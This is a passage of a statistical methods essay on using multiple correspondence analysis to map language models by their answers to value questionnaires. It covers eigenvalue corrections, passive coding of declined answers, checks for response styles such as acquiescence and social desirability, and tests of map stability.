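Another way to find an axis shows more clearly what its eigenvalue means. Every model starts with a score. Every answer then gets the average score of the models that chose it, and every model gets a new score, the average of its answers' scores. If the new scores are the old ones multiplied by a constant, the scores form an axis and the constant is its eigenvalue. *Co-clustering based exploratory analysis of mixed-type data tables* (2022) gives the same condition in matrix form. An older name for correspondence analysis, reciprocal averaging, describes this procedure.

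The calculation for axis 2 starts with a score of 1 for the eight models that answered everything and −4 for the two that declined questions, so that the average is 0. Answers 1A, 1D, 2A and 2D then score 1, and 1R and 2R score −4. Answers 3A and 3D both score 0, because four models scoring 1 and one scoring −4 chose each of them. The new score of AAA is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, and that of RRA is (−4 − 4 + 0)/3 = −8/3. Both are two thirds of the old scores, so the eigenvalue is 0.667.

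An axis's eigenvalue is the average, over the questions, of the share of the models' variance on that axis that their answers to each question explain. On axis 2, whether a model declined question 1 fully determines its position, and so does whether it declined question 2, but its answer to question 3 explains none of the variance, so the eigenvalue is (1 + 1 + 0)/3. On axis 1, the shares are 98%, 98% and 90%, which average 0.953. An eigenvalue can therefore never exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if every question fully determines a model's position on the axis.

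The individual shares can reveal a question that does not belong with the others. Greenacre's *From Correspondence Analysis to Multiple and Joint Correspondence Analysis* analyses four statements about science that 871 West Germans rated on five-point scales in 1993. The first eigenvalue is 0.457, the average of 0.510, 0.579, 0.627 and 0.113 for the four statements. The fourth statement, that science will solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life, has by far the lowest value and is the only one worded in favour of science.

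### Linking models to answers

The averaging procedure also gives the transition formulas, which connect the two sets of points on the map. On each axis:

- A model's coordinate is the average coordinate of its Q answers, divided by √λ.
- An answer's coordinate is the average coordinate of the models that gave it, divided by √λ.

RRA's answers have coordinates −2, −2 and 0 on axis 2. Their average is −1.33, and dividing by √0.667 = 0.816 gives −1.63, as in the table. Le Roux gives a real example from the British survey of tastes. Respondent 235 chose news programmes, costume dramas, Renaissance art and French restaurants, whose coordinates on the first axis average −1.129. Dividing by the square root of the eigenvalue, 0.4004, gives the respondent's coordinate, −1.785.

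Dividing by √λ pushes points outwards, since λ is at most 1. A model is therefore not exactly at the average of its answers, and the distance between a model and an answer on the map has no direct meaning. We can still interpret direction, because a model lies far out on one side of an axis when most of its answers do.

Distances between answers also need to be interpreted with caution. According to Greenacre, the squared distance between two answers to the same question depends only on how common they are. Answers 1A and 1D are √5 apart in the full space because each has a share of 0.4, and they would still be √5 apart if the models had answered the other questions completely differently. Greenacre finds this hard to justify, but notes that MCA still recovers interesting patterns and that a map of the leading axes seems more valid than the full space it comes from. This is one reason to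 treat the distances between models as the basic result and the answers' positions as an aid to interpreting those distances.

The first transition formula can also place a supplementary model, such as a fine-tuned one. A model that answers AAD has answers at +1.11, +1.11 and −0.95 on axis 1, so the formula places it at +0.43. On axis 2 it is at +0.41, the same position as AAA. The formula can only use answers that are already on the map. If the new model declined question 3, the formula could not use that response because the map has no category 3R.

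Software may plot a characteristic such as the developer either at the average position of the developer's models or at that average divided by √λ, as if the developer were an answer. In Nenadić and Greenacre's example from the German survey, the point for men on the first axis is at −0.097 as a plain average and at −0.143 after the division. They prefer the plain average. It is also easier to interpret on a map of models, because it lies in the middle of the models it represents. On an axis with an eigenvalue (λ) of 0.2, the division would put the developer more than twice as far from the origin.

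### Simple correspondence analysis

The four steps above were originally designed for a table of counts, such as how often each of several authors uses each punctuation mark. Using them on such a table is called simple correspondence analysis. MCA applies the same calculation to an indicator matrix.

Abdi and Williams (2022), in *Correspondence Analysis*, explain the method with the punctuation of six French writers. Rousseau's row has 7,836 periods, 13,112 commas and 6,026 other marks, while Zola's has more than 560,000 marks. PCA of these counts mostly measures how much each author wrote. To show this, they invent an author, Aloz, who punctuates exactly like Zola but wrote about a sixtieth as much, and PCA places Aloz farther from Zola than from any of the other five. Correspondence analysis first turns each row into proportions, called a profile, so Aloz and Zola would share a point. To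 get the squared distance between two authors, it takes the squared difference between their proportions for each type of mark, divides it by that type's overall proportion, and adds up the results.

In a count table, total inertia measures how much the rows differ. It equals the chi-square statistic, the usual measure of association in such a table, divided by the total count. For the six writers it is only 0.0234, out of a possible maximum of 2, because they all punctuate in broadly similar ways. These small differences are certainly real, because with about 1.4 million marks the chi-square statistic is about 33,000.

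One could also tabulate how often each language model agrees, disagrees and declines. In the example, AAA becomes (3, 0, 0) and RRA becomes (1, 0, 2). Simple correspondence analysis of that table gives two axes with eigenvalues of 0.949 and 0.615, and almost the same picture as MCA. The pictures match only because the ten models answer so consistently. The counts don't show which answer went with which question, so a model that accepts abortion and rejects the death penalty would have the same row as one that does the reverse. A count table is a better choice when there are no fixed questions. For instance, an analyst could count how often each model expresses each of the values that Huang and colleagues extracted from conversations, and map the models by their profiles.

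Simple correspondence analysis can also cross two questions, with the answers to one as rows and the answers to the other as columns. This is the two-question case of MCA. Crossing questions 1 and 3 of the example gives this table:

| | 3A | 3D |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 4 | 0 |
| 1D | 0 | 4 |
| 1R | 1 | 1 |

A table with I rows and J columns has at most min(I − 1, J − 1) axes. This table has one, with an inertia of 0.8, and it accounts for all the association between the two questions.

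### Why the raw percentages are too low

MCA on the same two questions returns three axes, with eigenvalues of 0.947, 0.5 and 0.053. The first axis has the same meaning as before, but its share falls from 100% to 63%. The second axis only separates models that declined question 1 from those that answered it, a distinction unrelated to question 3.

The Burt matrix crosses every question with every other question and with itself. Greenacre explains that crossing a question with itself gives a trivial table, since everyone who chose an answer chose that answer, but this table contains a lot of inertia. The indicator matrix includes the same trivial information, and MCA needs extra axes to represent it. These axes inflate the total inertia, so the leading axes look less important than they are.

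The effect grows with the number of answer options. An eigenvalue can't exceed 1 and total inertia is K/Q − 1, so with three options per question no axis can account for more than half the inertia. With ten options, the limit is one ninth, or 11%. The first axis of Le Roux's survey of tastes clearly separates people who like news, documentaries and costume dramas from people who like soap operas, comedies and horror films. It accounts for just 6.4% of the inertia, a share that somebody used to PCA would probably dismiss.

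Benzécri proposed a correction in 1979. An axis that reflects a single question and has no connection with the others has an eigenvalue of 1/Q, as the 0.5 above illustrates. The average eigenvalue is also 1/Q if the analysis has its full K − Q axes, counting any that are zero. Benzécri therefore keeps only axes with eigenvalues above 1/Q and replaces each eigenvalue by

λ′ = (Q/(Q − 1))² × (λ − 1/Q)².

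For the two questions, this turns 0.947 into 0.8, exactly the inertia from simple correspondence analysis. In the full example, 1/Q is 0.333, so axis 3 drops out. Axis 1 becomes 2.25 × 0.620² = 0.865 and axis 2 becomes 2.25 × 0.333² = 0.25. Benzécri divides each by their sum, 1.115, which gives 78% and 22%.

Benzécri's percentages always add up to 100, which Greenacre considers too optimistic because the retained axes do not reproduce the data exactly. Greenacre divides the same corrected eigenvalues by the average inertia of the tables that cross two different questions. In the example, the table for questions 1 and 2, which match perfectly, has an inertia of 2, and the other two tables have 0.8 each. The average is 1.2, so the axes account for 72% and 21%. The remaining 7% is association between the questions that the two axes do not reproduce. The average also equals Q/(Q − 1) times the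 difference between the sum of the squared raw eigenvalues and (K − Q)/Q², which avoids computing every table when there are many questions.

| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, from the indicator matrix | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| Raw, from the Burt matrix | 67% | 33% | 0.2% |
| Benzécri's correction | 78% | 22% | – |
| Greenacre's correction | 72% | 21% | – |

The Burt matrix gives different raw percentages because its eigenvalues are the squares of the indicator matrix's. In the German survey, the first two axes account for 22.2% of the inertia with the indicator matrix, 35.1% with the Burt matrix, and 79.1% after Greenacre's correction. These figures describe almost the same map, so a percentage means little unless the analyst says how it was calculated. The commercial statistics program JMP offers both corrections, according to its manual page *Show Adjusted Inertia* (2026).

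Greenacre's percentage is the better measure of fit to report because it allows for error. Benzécri's is still worth giving alongside it, since much of the research in Bourdieu's tradition uses it. Le Roux calls Benzécri's percentages "modified rates" and warns that they are not shares of variance. In the survey of tastes, they raise the figure for the first axis from 6.4% to 48%. Joint correspondence analysis, another method that Greenacre describes, leaves out the trivial tables from the start. It raises the fit in the German survey from 79.1% to 85.7%, but that gain hardly seems worth the extra complication. The analyst has to choose the number of axes beforehand, and the first two axes of a three-axis solution differ from those of a two-axis solution.

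Neither correction accounts for chance, which matters more with 60 models than with 1,215 people. Even when the answers are random, eigenvalues vary around their average, so some always exceed 1/Q. If 60 models answered 30 three-option questions at random, the largest eigenvalue should be about 0.12 according to random matrix theory, nearly four times the threshold of 0.033. To check for this in any table, one can shuffle each question's answers among the models, which destroys the associations between questions, and run MCA again. An axis is not worth interpreting if its eigenvalue is no larger than those from a few hundred shuffled tables.

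Fuzzy coding lowers the total inertia below K/Q − 1, and 1/Q is then too high a threshold for an axis that reflects a single question. For example, if half the models agree with a statement 80% of the time and the other half agree 20% of the time, the question contributes 0.36/Q to the total inertia. It would contribute 1/Q if each model always gave its more frequent answer. For a fuzzy table, it is safer to report the eigenvalues next to those from shuffled tables, and to calculate the corrected percentages only for the version that records each model's most frequent answers.

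### Making "declined" passive

In the example, two models that each declined two questions create an axis with 40% of the inertia. An analyst interested only in opinions may not want this axis. Le Roux (1999) proposed specific MCA in *Analyse spécifique d'un nuage euclidien* for questionnaires with missing answers. It makes the categories for declined questions passive but keeps the respondents.

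The modified procedure still computes the residuals s from the full table, including the columns for declining, but deletes those columns before applying the singular value decomposition. When one model gives an active answer and the other declines, the question now adds only 1/f for the active answer, instead of 1/f + 1/f′. The squared distance between AAA and RRA falls from 5 to (2.5 + 2.5)/3 = 1.67.

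| | "Declined" active | "Declined" passive |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of the agree–disagree axis | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Eigenvalue of the answer–decline axis | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| Eigenvalue of the axis separating RRA from RRD | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Total inertia | 1.667 | 1.133 |
| Squared distance of AAA from the centre | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| Squared distance of RRA from the centre | 3.00 | 0.87 |

The agree–disagree axis now accounts for 84% of the inertia and the answer–decline axis for 12%. The decliners, previously the most extreme models, are now closer to the centre than the others. They are still separated from the other models on axis 2, at −0.73 compared with +0.18. Passive coding removes what the decliners have in common with each other, but they still lack the answers that everyone else gave. A weak answer–decline axis can therefore remain in a specific MCA without reflecting a difference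 of opinion.

The other two axes stay unchanged only because declining has a coordinate of 0 on both. In real data, models that decline will usually favor particular answers to other questions, and making the category passive then rotates the axes as well as shrinking them. The eigenvalues can't increase, since the procedure only removes inertia.

The order of the steps affects the distances. If the analyst deletes the columns for declining before computing the residuals, RRA's row contains a single 1, so agreeing with question 3 makes up its whole profile. The same answer makes up only a third of AAA's profile. The squared distance between them becomes 3.76, and more than half of it comes from question 3, even though they answered that question identically. Nenadić and Greenacre keep the row and column totals of the full table for this reason. The R function *speMCA* also keeps them, and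 it accepts a list of categories to make passive. Nicolas Robette, who wrote the function, gives an example in which the list contains the five "no answer" categories of a survey about music.

No settled correction exists for the percentages of a specific MCA. Nenadić and Greenacre left the question open in 2005, and Benzécri's formula would give misleading results here. The answer–decline axis has an eigenvalue of 0.133, below the threshold of 0.333, so the formula would assign 100% to the agree–disagree axis. Reporting the eigenvalues of both versions side by side, as in the table above, is clearer because the drop from 0.667 to 0.133 shows how much of the answer–decline axis came from declining.

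## Reading the axes and separating values from answering habits

MCA produces axes without names, and researchers can easily mislabel them. An axis that seems to separate liberal from conservative models may instead separate models that tend to agree with statements from models that tend to disagree. French statisticians have a procedure for interpreting axes that prevents many hasty labels, but it can't distinguish values from answering habits, so a map of models needs extra checks.

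### From contributions to a name

The analyst first has to decide how many axes to read. Comparing the eigenvalues with 1/Q or with shuffled tables rules out the weakest axes but can leave too many. In the British survey of tastes, 12 of the 25 axes have eigenvalues above 1/Q, but Le Roux interprets only three, which account for 81% of Benzécri's modified rates. The eigenvalues fall by 12%, 7% and 5% over the first three steps, then decline slowly and evenly after the fourth axis. When two neighbouring axes have almost equal eigenvalues, changing a few answers could rotate them, so it is safer to describe the plane they form than to name each axis.

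Le Roux and Rouanet (1998), in *Interpreting Axes in Multiple Correspondence Analysis*, demonstrate the rest of the procedure on a 1969 survey of 1,049 French workers. The workers answered four questions, each with eight possible answers: which union's candidates they would support in workplace elections, which union they belonged to, how they had voted for president, and which party they felt closest to. Each question contributes between 22% and 28% of the first axis, so the axis's name has to reflect all four. The third axis is mainly political, because the two political questions contribute 70% of it, and the fourth is mainly about unions.

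The next step is to list the categories with above-average contributions, which with 32 categories means above 3.1%. Support for the CGT, a union with close links to the Communist Party, has a weight of 0.0825 and a coordinate of −1.09 on the first axis, so its contribution is 0.0825 × 1.09² / 0.611, or 16%. CGT membership, a vote for the Communist candidate Jacques Duclos and sympathy for the Communist Party each contribute about as much, and the four categories together account for 69% of the axis. On the other side, a vote for Georges Pompidou, sympathy for his Gaullist party and belonging to no union together account for another 15%.

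Le Roux and Rouanet then check how well the contrast between these categories summarizes each question. For two categories with weights p and p′ and coordinates y and y′, the gap between them contributes pp′/(p + p′) × (y − y′)². The gap between Duclos and Pompidou accounts for 89% of the presidential question's contribution to the axis, so ignoring the other six answers loses little. Finally, they look for people who gave the whole combination of answers. They found that 81 workers gave all four communist answers and 33 gave one of the two opposite combinations. On the second axis, one of the eight combinations that the categories suggested had no respondents. This step is worth copying for models, because without it a report could describe a typical "cautious traditionalist" model that doesn't exist.

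A good name for an axis describes both ends. Benzécri advised finding what the points on the right have in common, doing the same for those on the left, and then stating the contrast concisely. The workers' first axis, for example, is better named "communist CGT members against non-union Gaullists" than "communism", which describes only one end.

The first study proposed above has 90 categories and 60 models, so the average contribution is 1.1% for a category and, if the models are weighted equally, 1.7% for a model. It also helps to add up the models' contributions by family, because if one family accounts for most of an axis, the axis mainly describes how that family differs from the rest, however the categories might be interpreted.

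A category that contributes a lot to an axis may still be poorly represented by it. Costume drama contributes 12.7% of the first axis of British tastes, more than any other category. Its squared coordinate on that axis is 1.76 and its squared distance from the centre is 7.68, so the axis represents only 23% of what distinguishes people who prefer costume drama. Respondents can be poorly represented too. Respondent 7, who likes news, action films, landscapes and Indian restaurants, is close to the centre of the first plane, but that plane represents only 3% of the respondent's squared distance from the centre. It therefore shows almost nothing about how this person differs from the average. A language model in that position could easily be mistaken for a moderate, so a report should give the quality of representation for any model it singles out.

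### Linking the axes to developer, country and size

Once the axes have names, the analyst can test whether they are linked to supplementary characteristics such as a model's developer, size or reasoning setting. The usual measure is eta-squared, the share of the variance on an axis that lies between groups. Le Roux and Rouanet grouped workers by how they described their own politics and placed the five groups on the map as supplementary points. The variance between the groups was 0.347 on an axis with a total variance of 0.611, so eta-squared was 57%. Links are often much weaker. In the survey of 2,000 people in *GDA tutorial*, education explains 5.9% of the variance on the first axis of tastes, and age explains 14.2% of the variance on the second.

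With only 60 models, eta-squared can be large by chance. If a characteristic divides n models into k groups at random, the expected eta-squared is (k − 1)/(n − 1). Twelve developers would explain 19% of the variance on any axis on average even if the developer made no difference, while a reasoning setting with two values would explain 1.7%. The analyst can therefore compare eta-squared between characteristics only after shuffling the labels of each a few thousand times to see what values chance produces. Size and release date don't need to be split into groups, because the analyst can use their rank correlation with the axis.

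The test of typicality asks whether a particular group could be a random draw from all the respondents. It compares the group's average position with the averages of all possible groups of the same size. If the average is g standard deviations from the centre, the test statistic is

g × √(m(n − 1)/(n − m)),

where m is the size of the group and n the number of respondents. Values beyond about ±1.96 would occur in 5% of random draws. In *GDA tutorial*, the 475 most educated people are 0.38 standard deviations from the centre on the first axis, which gives a statistic of 9.5. A developer with five of 60 models would have to be 0.85 standard deviations from the centre to reach 1.96.

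By a separate rule of thumb from Le Roux, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations is notable and a gap of 1.0 is large. On the first axis of British tastes, men and women are 0.31 apart, which is not notable, while people aged 18–24 and 55–64 are 1.51 apart. The standard deviation on an axis is the square root of its eigenvalue λ, so plain averages have to be divided by √λ before applying the rule.

The size of a gap doesn't show whether it is statistically significant. The moderately educated group in *GDA tutorial* is only 0.11 from the centre, but with 357 people the difference is significant (p = 0.023). For models, the more common problem will be a large gap, such as 0.6 or 0.8, that could well be due to chance. It makes sense to require both a notable gap and a low p-value.

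The test of typicality treats every set of five models as equally likely, which is unrealistic when models come in families. To test for a difference between countries, the analyst should shuffle whole families. If five of 12 families are Chinese, there are 792 ways to choose five families, enough for a meaningful test. For the reasoning setting, the best comparison is between two runs of the same model that differ only in that setting, because reasoning models also tend to be newer. Without such pairs, the analyst can cross two characteristics, as Le Roux and Rouanet did with political position and trust in unions. Together these explained 64% of the first axis, against 57% for political position alone.

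### Answering habits in people and models

A response style is a habit of answering that doesn't depend on what the question asks, such as agreeing, declining or choosing the midpoint. In surveys of people, these habits can affect the results more than opinions do. Greenacre (2010), in *Positioning the “Middle” Category in Survey Research*, ran an MCA on eight questions about working women, answered by 46,638 people in 32 countries. The missing answers to all eight questions formed one cluster, the extreme answers a second, and the moderate and middle answers a third. These groupings were stronger than the attitude the questions were meant to measure.

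After Greenacre made the missing answers passive, the first axis opposed extreme to moderate answers, and the attitude to working women appeared only on the second. A single ordered scale can also produce an opposition between extreme and middling answers, which is known as the Guttman effect. The third axis separated the middle answers from the moderate ones on either side. Some people had apparently chosen "neither agree nor disagree" to avoid forming an opinion, and they were generally not the people who skipped questions. Greenacre found similar patterns in other large surveys.

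Language models also have response styles, but these can differ from people's. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) compares people with models that imitate survey respondents. People chose an endpoint of the scale for 27% of their answers, while GPT-5.4-mini did so for 2.4%. All the models chose the midpoint at least as often as people did. The tendency to agree varied much more across models. The median language model was 0.21 human standard deviations above people, but the systems the paper calls decision models ranged from 0.27 below to 3.54 above. One of them, Microsoft-Decision-1, answered most negated statements as if they had been positive.

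For MCA, the differences between models matter most. Avoiding the endpoints creates no axis if every model does it to the same degree, but a tendency to agree that varies by several standard deviations between models could easily create one. The models in this comparison were playing human respondents, so this range may differ when they answer for themselves.

A biased model may lean towards "no" rather than towards agreement. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about mostly legal texts, first as a choice between two labels (such as "valid" or "void") and then in yes/no form. In English, the models answered "no" between 31% and 203% more often than they had chosen the equivalent label. They seemed to favour the word itself, since four of the five also said "no" more often when asked whether they disagreed. There was no clear pattern in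 German or Polish, and the newest model dates from January 2025, so the direction of the bias has to be measured anew for each set of models.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, is harder to separate from values. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) reports a large effect in nine models that rated statements one at a time. The effect fell substantially when the models had to choose between two equally desirable statements and rate how strongly they preferred it. But a model that consistently gives tolerant answers because its developer trained it to does have tolerant values in the sense used here. Desirability is a problem when it makes answers on otherwise unrelated topics vary together, because a model's position on an axis then depends on how strongly it favors answers that make a good impression, whatever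 its values are.

### One dimension across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues provide the best evidence that a shared answering habit can dominate a comparison of models. Their 45 questionnaires covered personality, emotions, thinking styles, relationships, well-being and mental illness, and they class 11 of them as measures of values and attitudes. They reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model, based on the main dimension along which the models' own answers differed, then ran a PCA on the resulting table of 50 models by 45 scores.

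The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, the second for 12.0% and the third for 6.8%. Thirty-two of the 45 scores had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 in absolute value. The correlations were 0.946 for a questionnaire on empathy, 0.938 for one on mindfulness and 0.910 for one designed to detect socially desirable answers. One component would probably not have correlated so strongly with all three if the questionnaires had measured separate traits, as they are meant to in people.

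The 47.1% refers to the 45 summary scores, not to the individual answers. Reducing each questionnaire to its main dimension discards the other differences between the models' answers, which can make the shared component look stronger. For example, the main dimension accounts for only 12% of the variance in the answers about the Protestant work ethic and 34% in those about social dominance. In an MCA of the individual answers, the first axis would probably be less dominant.

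Plisiecki and colleagues interpreted the component in three ways. First, in a semantic analysis, they used word embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) to predict how strongly each of 1,324 questionnaire items correlated with the component. Items with high correlations tended to concern bodily symptoms and emotional distress, and items with low ones tended to resemble words about organizations and hospitality. The prediction was weak, explaining 6.9% of the variation in these correlations.

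Some of the items with the most extreme correlations did not seem to fit this interpretation, but this may be partly due to how answers were coded. Seven of the ten strongest negative correlations are for items from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales, such as "How I dress is important to me". The standard version codes answers from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for "very false for me". If the study kept those numbers, a negative correlation means that models high on the component agreed with the item, which fits the interpretation. MCA does not use the numbers, so it avoids this problem.

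To test the second interpretation, the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human. This reduced disagreement between models, cutting a typical item's variance by about 61%. Many of the items with the largest drops were about imagination, inner speech and empathy, but some were about persistence and appearance. The researchers then calculated a new score for each model from its original answers, giving more weight to items on which the human role had reduced disagreement most. This score correlated with the component at r = 0.864. The two scores are not independent, because both use the same original answers, and Plisiecki and colleagues describe the correlation as an in-sample check.

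The third source of evidence was ratings by three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis. They rated 300 items on six properties, and 289 of those items could be matched to the results. Items about inner life correlated more positively with the component, and items that would make a good impression correlated more negatively. Both associations remained when all six properties were analyzed together, with standardized coefficients of 0.233 for inner life and −0.406 for social desirability. Together, the six properties explained 22.1% of the variation in the items' transformed correlations with the component.

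Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that the component partly reflects how readily models attribute experiences to themselves and partly how strongly they favor socially desirable answers. Models at the high end, such as Cohere's Command R7B, claim more inner experience and describe their character less flatteringly than those at the low end, such as GPT-5.4-Pro. The researchers suspect that post-training is responsible, since developers may train models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. But they did not test this, and models from the same developer differ widely, which makes a deliberate policy less likely.

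This interpretation is plausible but incomplete. The 22.1% is a share of the variation between items, most of which remains unexplained, and it doesn't measure how much of the difference between models the two tendencies explain. The component also doesn't show whether any model has the experiences it reports. I expect the self-attribution part to matter less for a map of values, because questions about divorce or taxes don't ask about feelings or bodily sensations, but social desirability could matter just as much.

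### Checks to add to the study

The simplest safeguard is to include reversed questions. If a questionnaire has both "Income taxes should be higher" and "Income taxes should be lower", a model that agrees with both is following a habit. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) measures this habit with a balanced agreement index. The index is the average agreement, before any recoding, with statements worded in both directions. An analyst can calculate it for every model and correlate it with each axis. With 60 independent models, a correlation above about 0.25 would be statistically significant. If the members of each family behave almost identically, there are effectively 12 respondents, and the threshold rises to about 0.58.

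The reversed statements have to be real opposites. In the German survey that Greenacre and Pardo analysed, respondents agreed with both a statement favourable to women working and an unfavourable one in 30.1% of the paired answers. Some of that may be a habit of agreeing, but a person can sincerely believe that both spouses should earn money and that family life suffers when they do. Inserting "not" is also risky, since a model that misses the negation can seem to agree with both versions. If half the active statements point in each direction, a general tendency to agree should largely cancel out on an axis of values.

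Content-free questions test for habits more directly. One of the 45 questionnaires that Plisiecki and colleagues used asks about "gavagai", a nonsense word, and its source paper calls it a "measure of nothing". The main dimension of the models' answers to its eight items still explained 27.9% of the variance, so even meaningless questions can produce something that looks like a trait. On an MCA map, answers to such questions should be plotted as supplementary points. If "agree" and "disagree" with nonsense are more than 0.4 standard deviations apart on an axis, and shuffling the models rarely produces a gap that large, the axis probably includes a response style.

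Artificial respondents offer a version of the same test that requires no queries. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* uses one that always chooses the midpoint, so any pattern in its results must come from response style. An analyst can add supplementary points for respondents that always agree, always choose the middle category or always decline. If one of these points falls far out on an axis, that habit could be mistaken for the value at that end. The real models there may not have that habit, so the agreement index is still necessary.

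To check whether an axis reflects social desirability, several people who haven't seen the map can rate how good an impression each of the 90 answers would make. If the ratings closely follow the answers' coordinates on that axis across all six themes, the axis is better named for desirability than for any particular value. If they do so only within one theme, such as sexual morality, a difference in values remains the more likely explanation.

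Repeating the questions with a second respondent framing shows whether the models' positions depend on whom they are asked to answer for. The typical-human instruction is less useful here than it was for Plisiecki and colleagues. Models with different values may still give similar answers about what most people think, so even if their disagreement collapsed, that would not show that the original differences were artificial. A better choice is their third framing, which asked models to answer as themselves and give a best estimate even when uncertain. It produced a dominant component with 41.3% of the variance, close to the original 47.1%. But when the researchers applied the weighted score described above to both sets of answers, the two rankings of the models correlated at only 0.48. Individual models can therefore change position considerably even when the main dimension stays similar.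 In an MCA, the analyst can place each model's second set of answers on the original map as a supplementary point and measure how far it moves.

The last check compares the two maps recommended earlier, one with "declined" active and one with it passive. A single axis can mix refusals with opinions. The French workers' third axis, for example, separated committed Gaullists from people who gave no political answers. Anyone who looked only at the Gaullist end would have mistaken it for an ordinary political axis. If the models keep nearly the same order on an axis in both maps, refusals are not responsible for that axis. If the order changes, adding each model's share of declined answers as a supplementary variable will show how closely the original axis followed refusals.

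Asking 60 models ten reversed statements and eight content-free ones, ten times each, takes 10,800 requests. Repeating the 30 main questions ten times under a second framing takes another 18,000, so the additions need about half as many requests as the original study. An axis that fails a check can stay on the map under an accurate name, such as "agreeing versus disagreeing". The values may then be on the next axis, where Greenacre found the attitude to working women.

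## Testing whether the map depends on the choice of questions

An axis that passes every check for answering habits can still depend on how the analyst set up the study. The analyst chose the 30 questions, their wording and the models that answered them. Each choice needs its own test, because an axis that remains after the questions are reworded can still disappear when a few of them are replaced.

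### What one more question does

In the ten-model example, questions 1 and 2 drew identical answers, and the same two models declined both. Suppose the questionnaire had contained only one of these questions, or a third almost identical to them, with question 3 unchanged.

| | One such question | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue of the answer–decline axis | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Total inertia | 1.500 | 1.667 | 1.750 |
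| Raw share of the answer–decline axis | 33% | 40% | 43% |
| Share after Benzécri's correction | 0% | 22% | 33% |
| Squared distance from a model that always agrees to the decliner that agrees with question 3 | 3.75 | 5.00 | 5.63 |
| Squared distance from a model that always agrees to one that always disagrees | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4.75 |

Each added copy increases the refusal axis's share, even though no model has changed. With m copies, the raw share is m/(2m + 1), which approaches one half as m grows. Benzécri's correction is even more sensitive to copies, because it counts only association between questions and near-duplicates are perfectly associated. The distances between models also change. With one such question, the agreeing models are closer to the decliner than to the models that always disagree, and with two the order reverses.

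Copying question 3 instead reduces the refusal axis from 40% to 33%. Real questionnaires rarely contain exact copies, but two questions about abortion can come close.

### Comparing two maps of the same models

Every test of stability produces a second map to compare with the first, but comparing them by eye is unreliable. Replacing even one question can flip an axis, or make two axes with similar eigenvalues swap places or rotate into mixtures of each other. Averaging a model's coordinates over many runs without correcting for this can place it at 0 when it was at +1 in half of them and at −1 in the rest.

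Procrustes rotation solves the problem by turning, reflecting and rescaling one map until it fits the other as closely as possible. Let X and Y be the two tables of coordinates, with one row per model and the same number of axes:

1. Centre each table and divide it by the square root of its sum of squares, so that its squared entries add up to 1.
2. Apply a singular value decomposition to X′Y, the transpose of X times Y. This gives X′Y = UDV′, with the singular values on the diagonal of D.
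3. Multiply Y by VU′ to rotate it, then by the sum of the singular values to rescale it.
4. Report that sum, which is the Procrustes correlation. It equals 1 if the maps have the same shape, and 1 minus its square is the share of X's spread that the fitted map misses.

The RV coefficient needs no rotation. It compares XX′ with YY′, two tables that have a row and a column for every model and record how far each pair of models lies in the same direction from the centre:

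RV = tr(XX′YY′) / √(tr(XX′XX′) × tr(YY′YY′)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Flips, swaps and rotations leave these tables unchanged, and the two maps can have different numbers of axes. If the models have unequal weights, both measures require multiplying each model's row by the square root of its weight first.

Unrelated maps also score above zero by chance. With 60 independent models and two equally important axes per map, the Procrustes correlation averages about 0.15 and RV about 0.03. With 12 independent models, the averages rise to about 0.35 and 0.18. Adding axes also raises them. With 60 models and 20 equally important axes per map, RV would be about 0.34.

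A high Procrustes correlation or RV coefficient doesn't guarantee that the axes kept their importance, so the eigenvalues are worth reporting too. In the example, the two-axis maps with one and with three declined questions have a Procrustes correlation of 0.99 and an RV of 0.97, even though the agreeing models' nearest neighbours changed. Both measures also ignore rotation, so a high value is evidence that the plane is stable, but not that the names of its axes still apply. To check the names, the analyst can match each axis to the one on the other map that correlates with it most strongly, ignoring the sign, and report that correlation.

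### Five tests that need no new answers

The simplest test is to split the 30 questions into two sets of 15, run an MCA on each and compare the maps. Two kinds of split are useful. In a few hundred random splits, each half gets two or three of the five questions on every theme. In the ten possible splits that keep themes whole, each half gets all the questions on three themes. If an axis appears in both halves when the themes are divided but not when they are kept whole, it reflects particular themes, even if it looks general on the full map.

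Maps based on 15 questions are noisier than maps based on all 30. If r is the correlation between the models' positions on matching axes of the two half-maps, the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), estimates the reliability of the whole questionnaire. For example, a correlation of 0.60 between halves gives an estimated reliability of 0.75.

Resampling questions shows how much a result depends on a few of them. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave five models the Political Compass in three languages. This online test uses 62 statements to place respondents on economic and social scales from −10 to 10. They then redrew the statements at random with replacement 10,000 times. Mistral Large's economic score was 1.31 points further left in French than in English, but redrawing the statements gave a 95% interval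 from −3.19 to 0.94, which includes zero. The difference had a standard deviation of only 0.32 across four repeated runs, so repeating the same questions would have made the result look far more secure than it was.

Drawing questions with replacement suits MCA less well than a test with fixed scales, because in MCA a question drawn four times counts as four identical questions. In a sample of 30 questions, those four would create an axis with an eigenvalue of at least 4/30 (0.133), higher than the roughly 0.12 that the largest axis reaches when 60 models answer at random. About 40% of samples drawn this way include some question at least four times. Drawing 20 of the 30 questions without replacement avoids the problem.

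The third test drops one theme at a time. A map of 25 questions shares most of its data with the full map, so the two will look alike whichever questions are dropped. Each map should therefore be compared with maps that leave out five questions from different themes. If dropping the questions on sexual morality changes the first axis much more than dropping five mixed questions does, the axis should be named after sexual morality.

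To test whether the map depends on the choice of models, the analyst drops one family at a time, computes the map from the other eleven, and adds the dropped family as supplementary points. If an axis disappears without the Qwen derivatives, it described how they differ from the other models. If the axis remains and the Qwen derivatives land in roughly their old positions, the axis does not depend on them.

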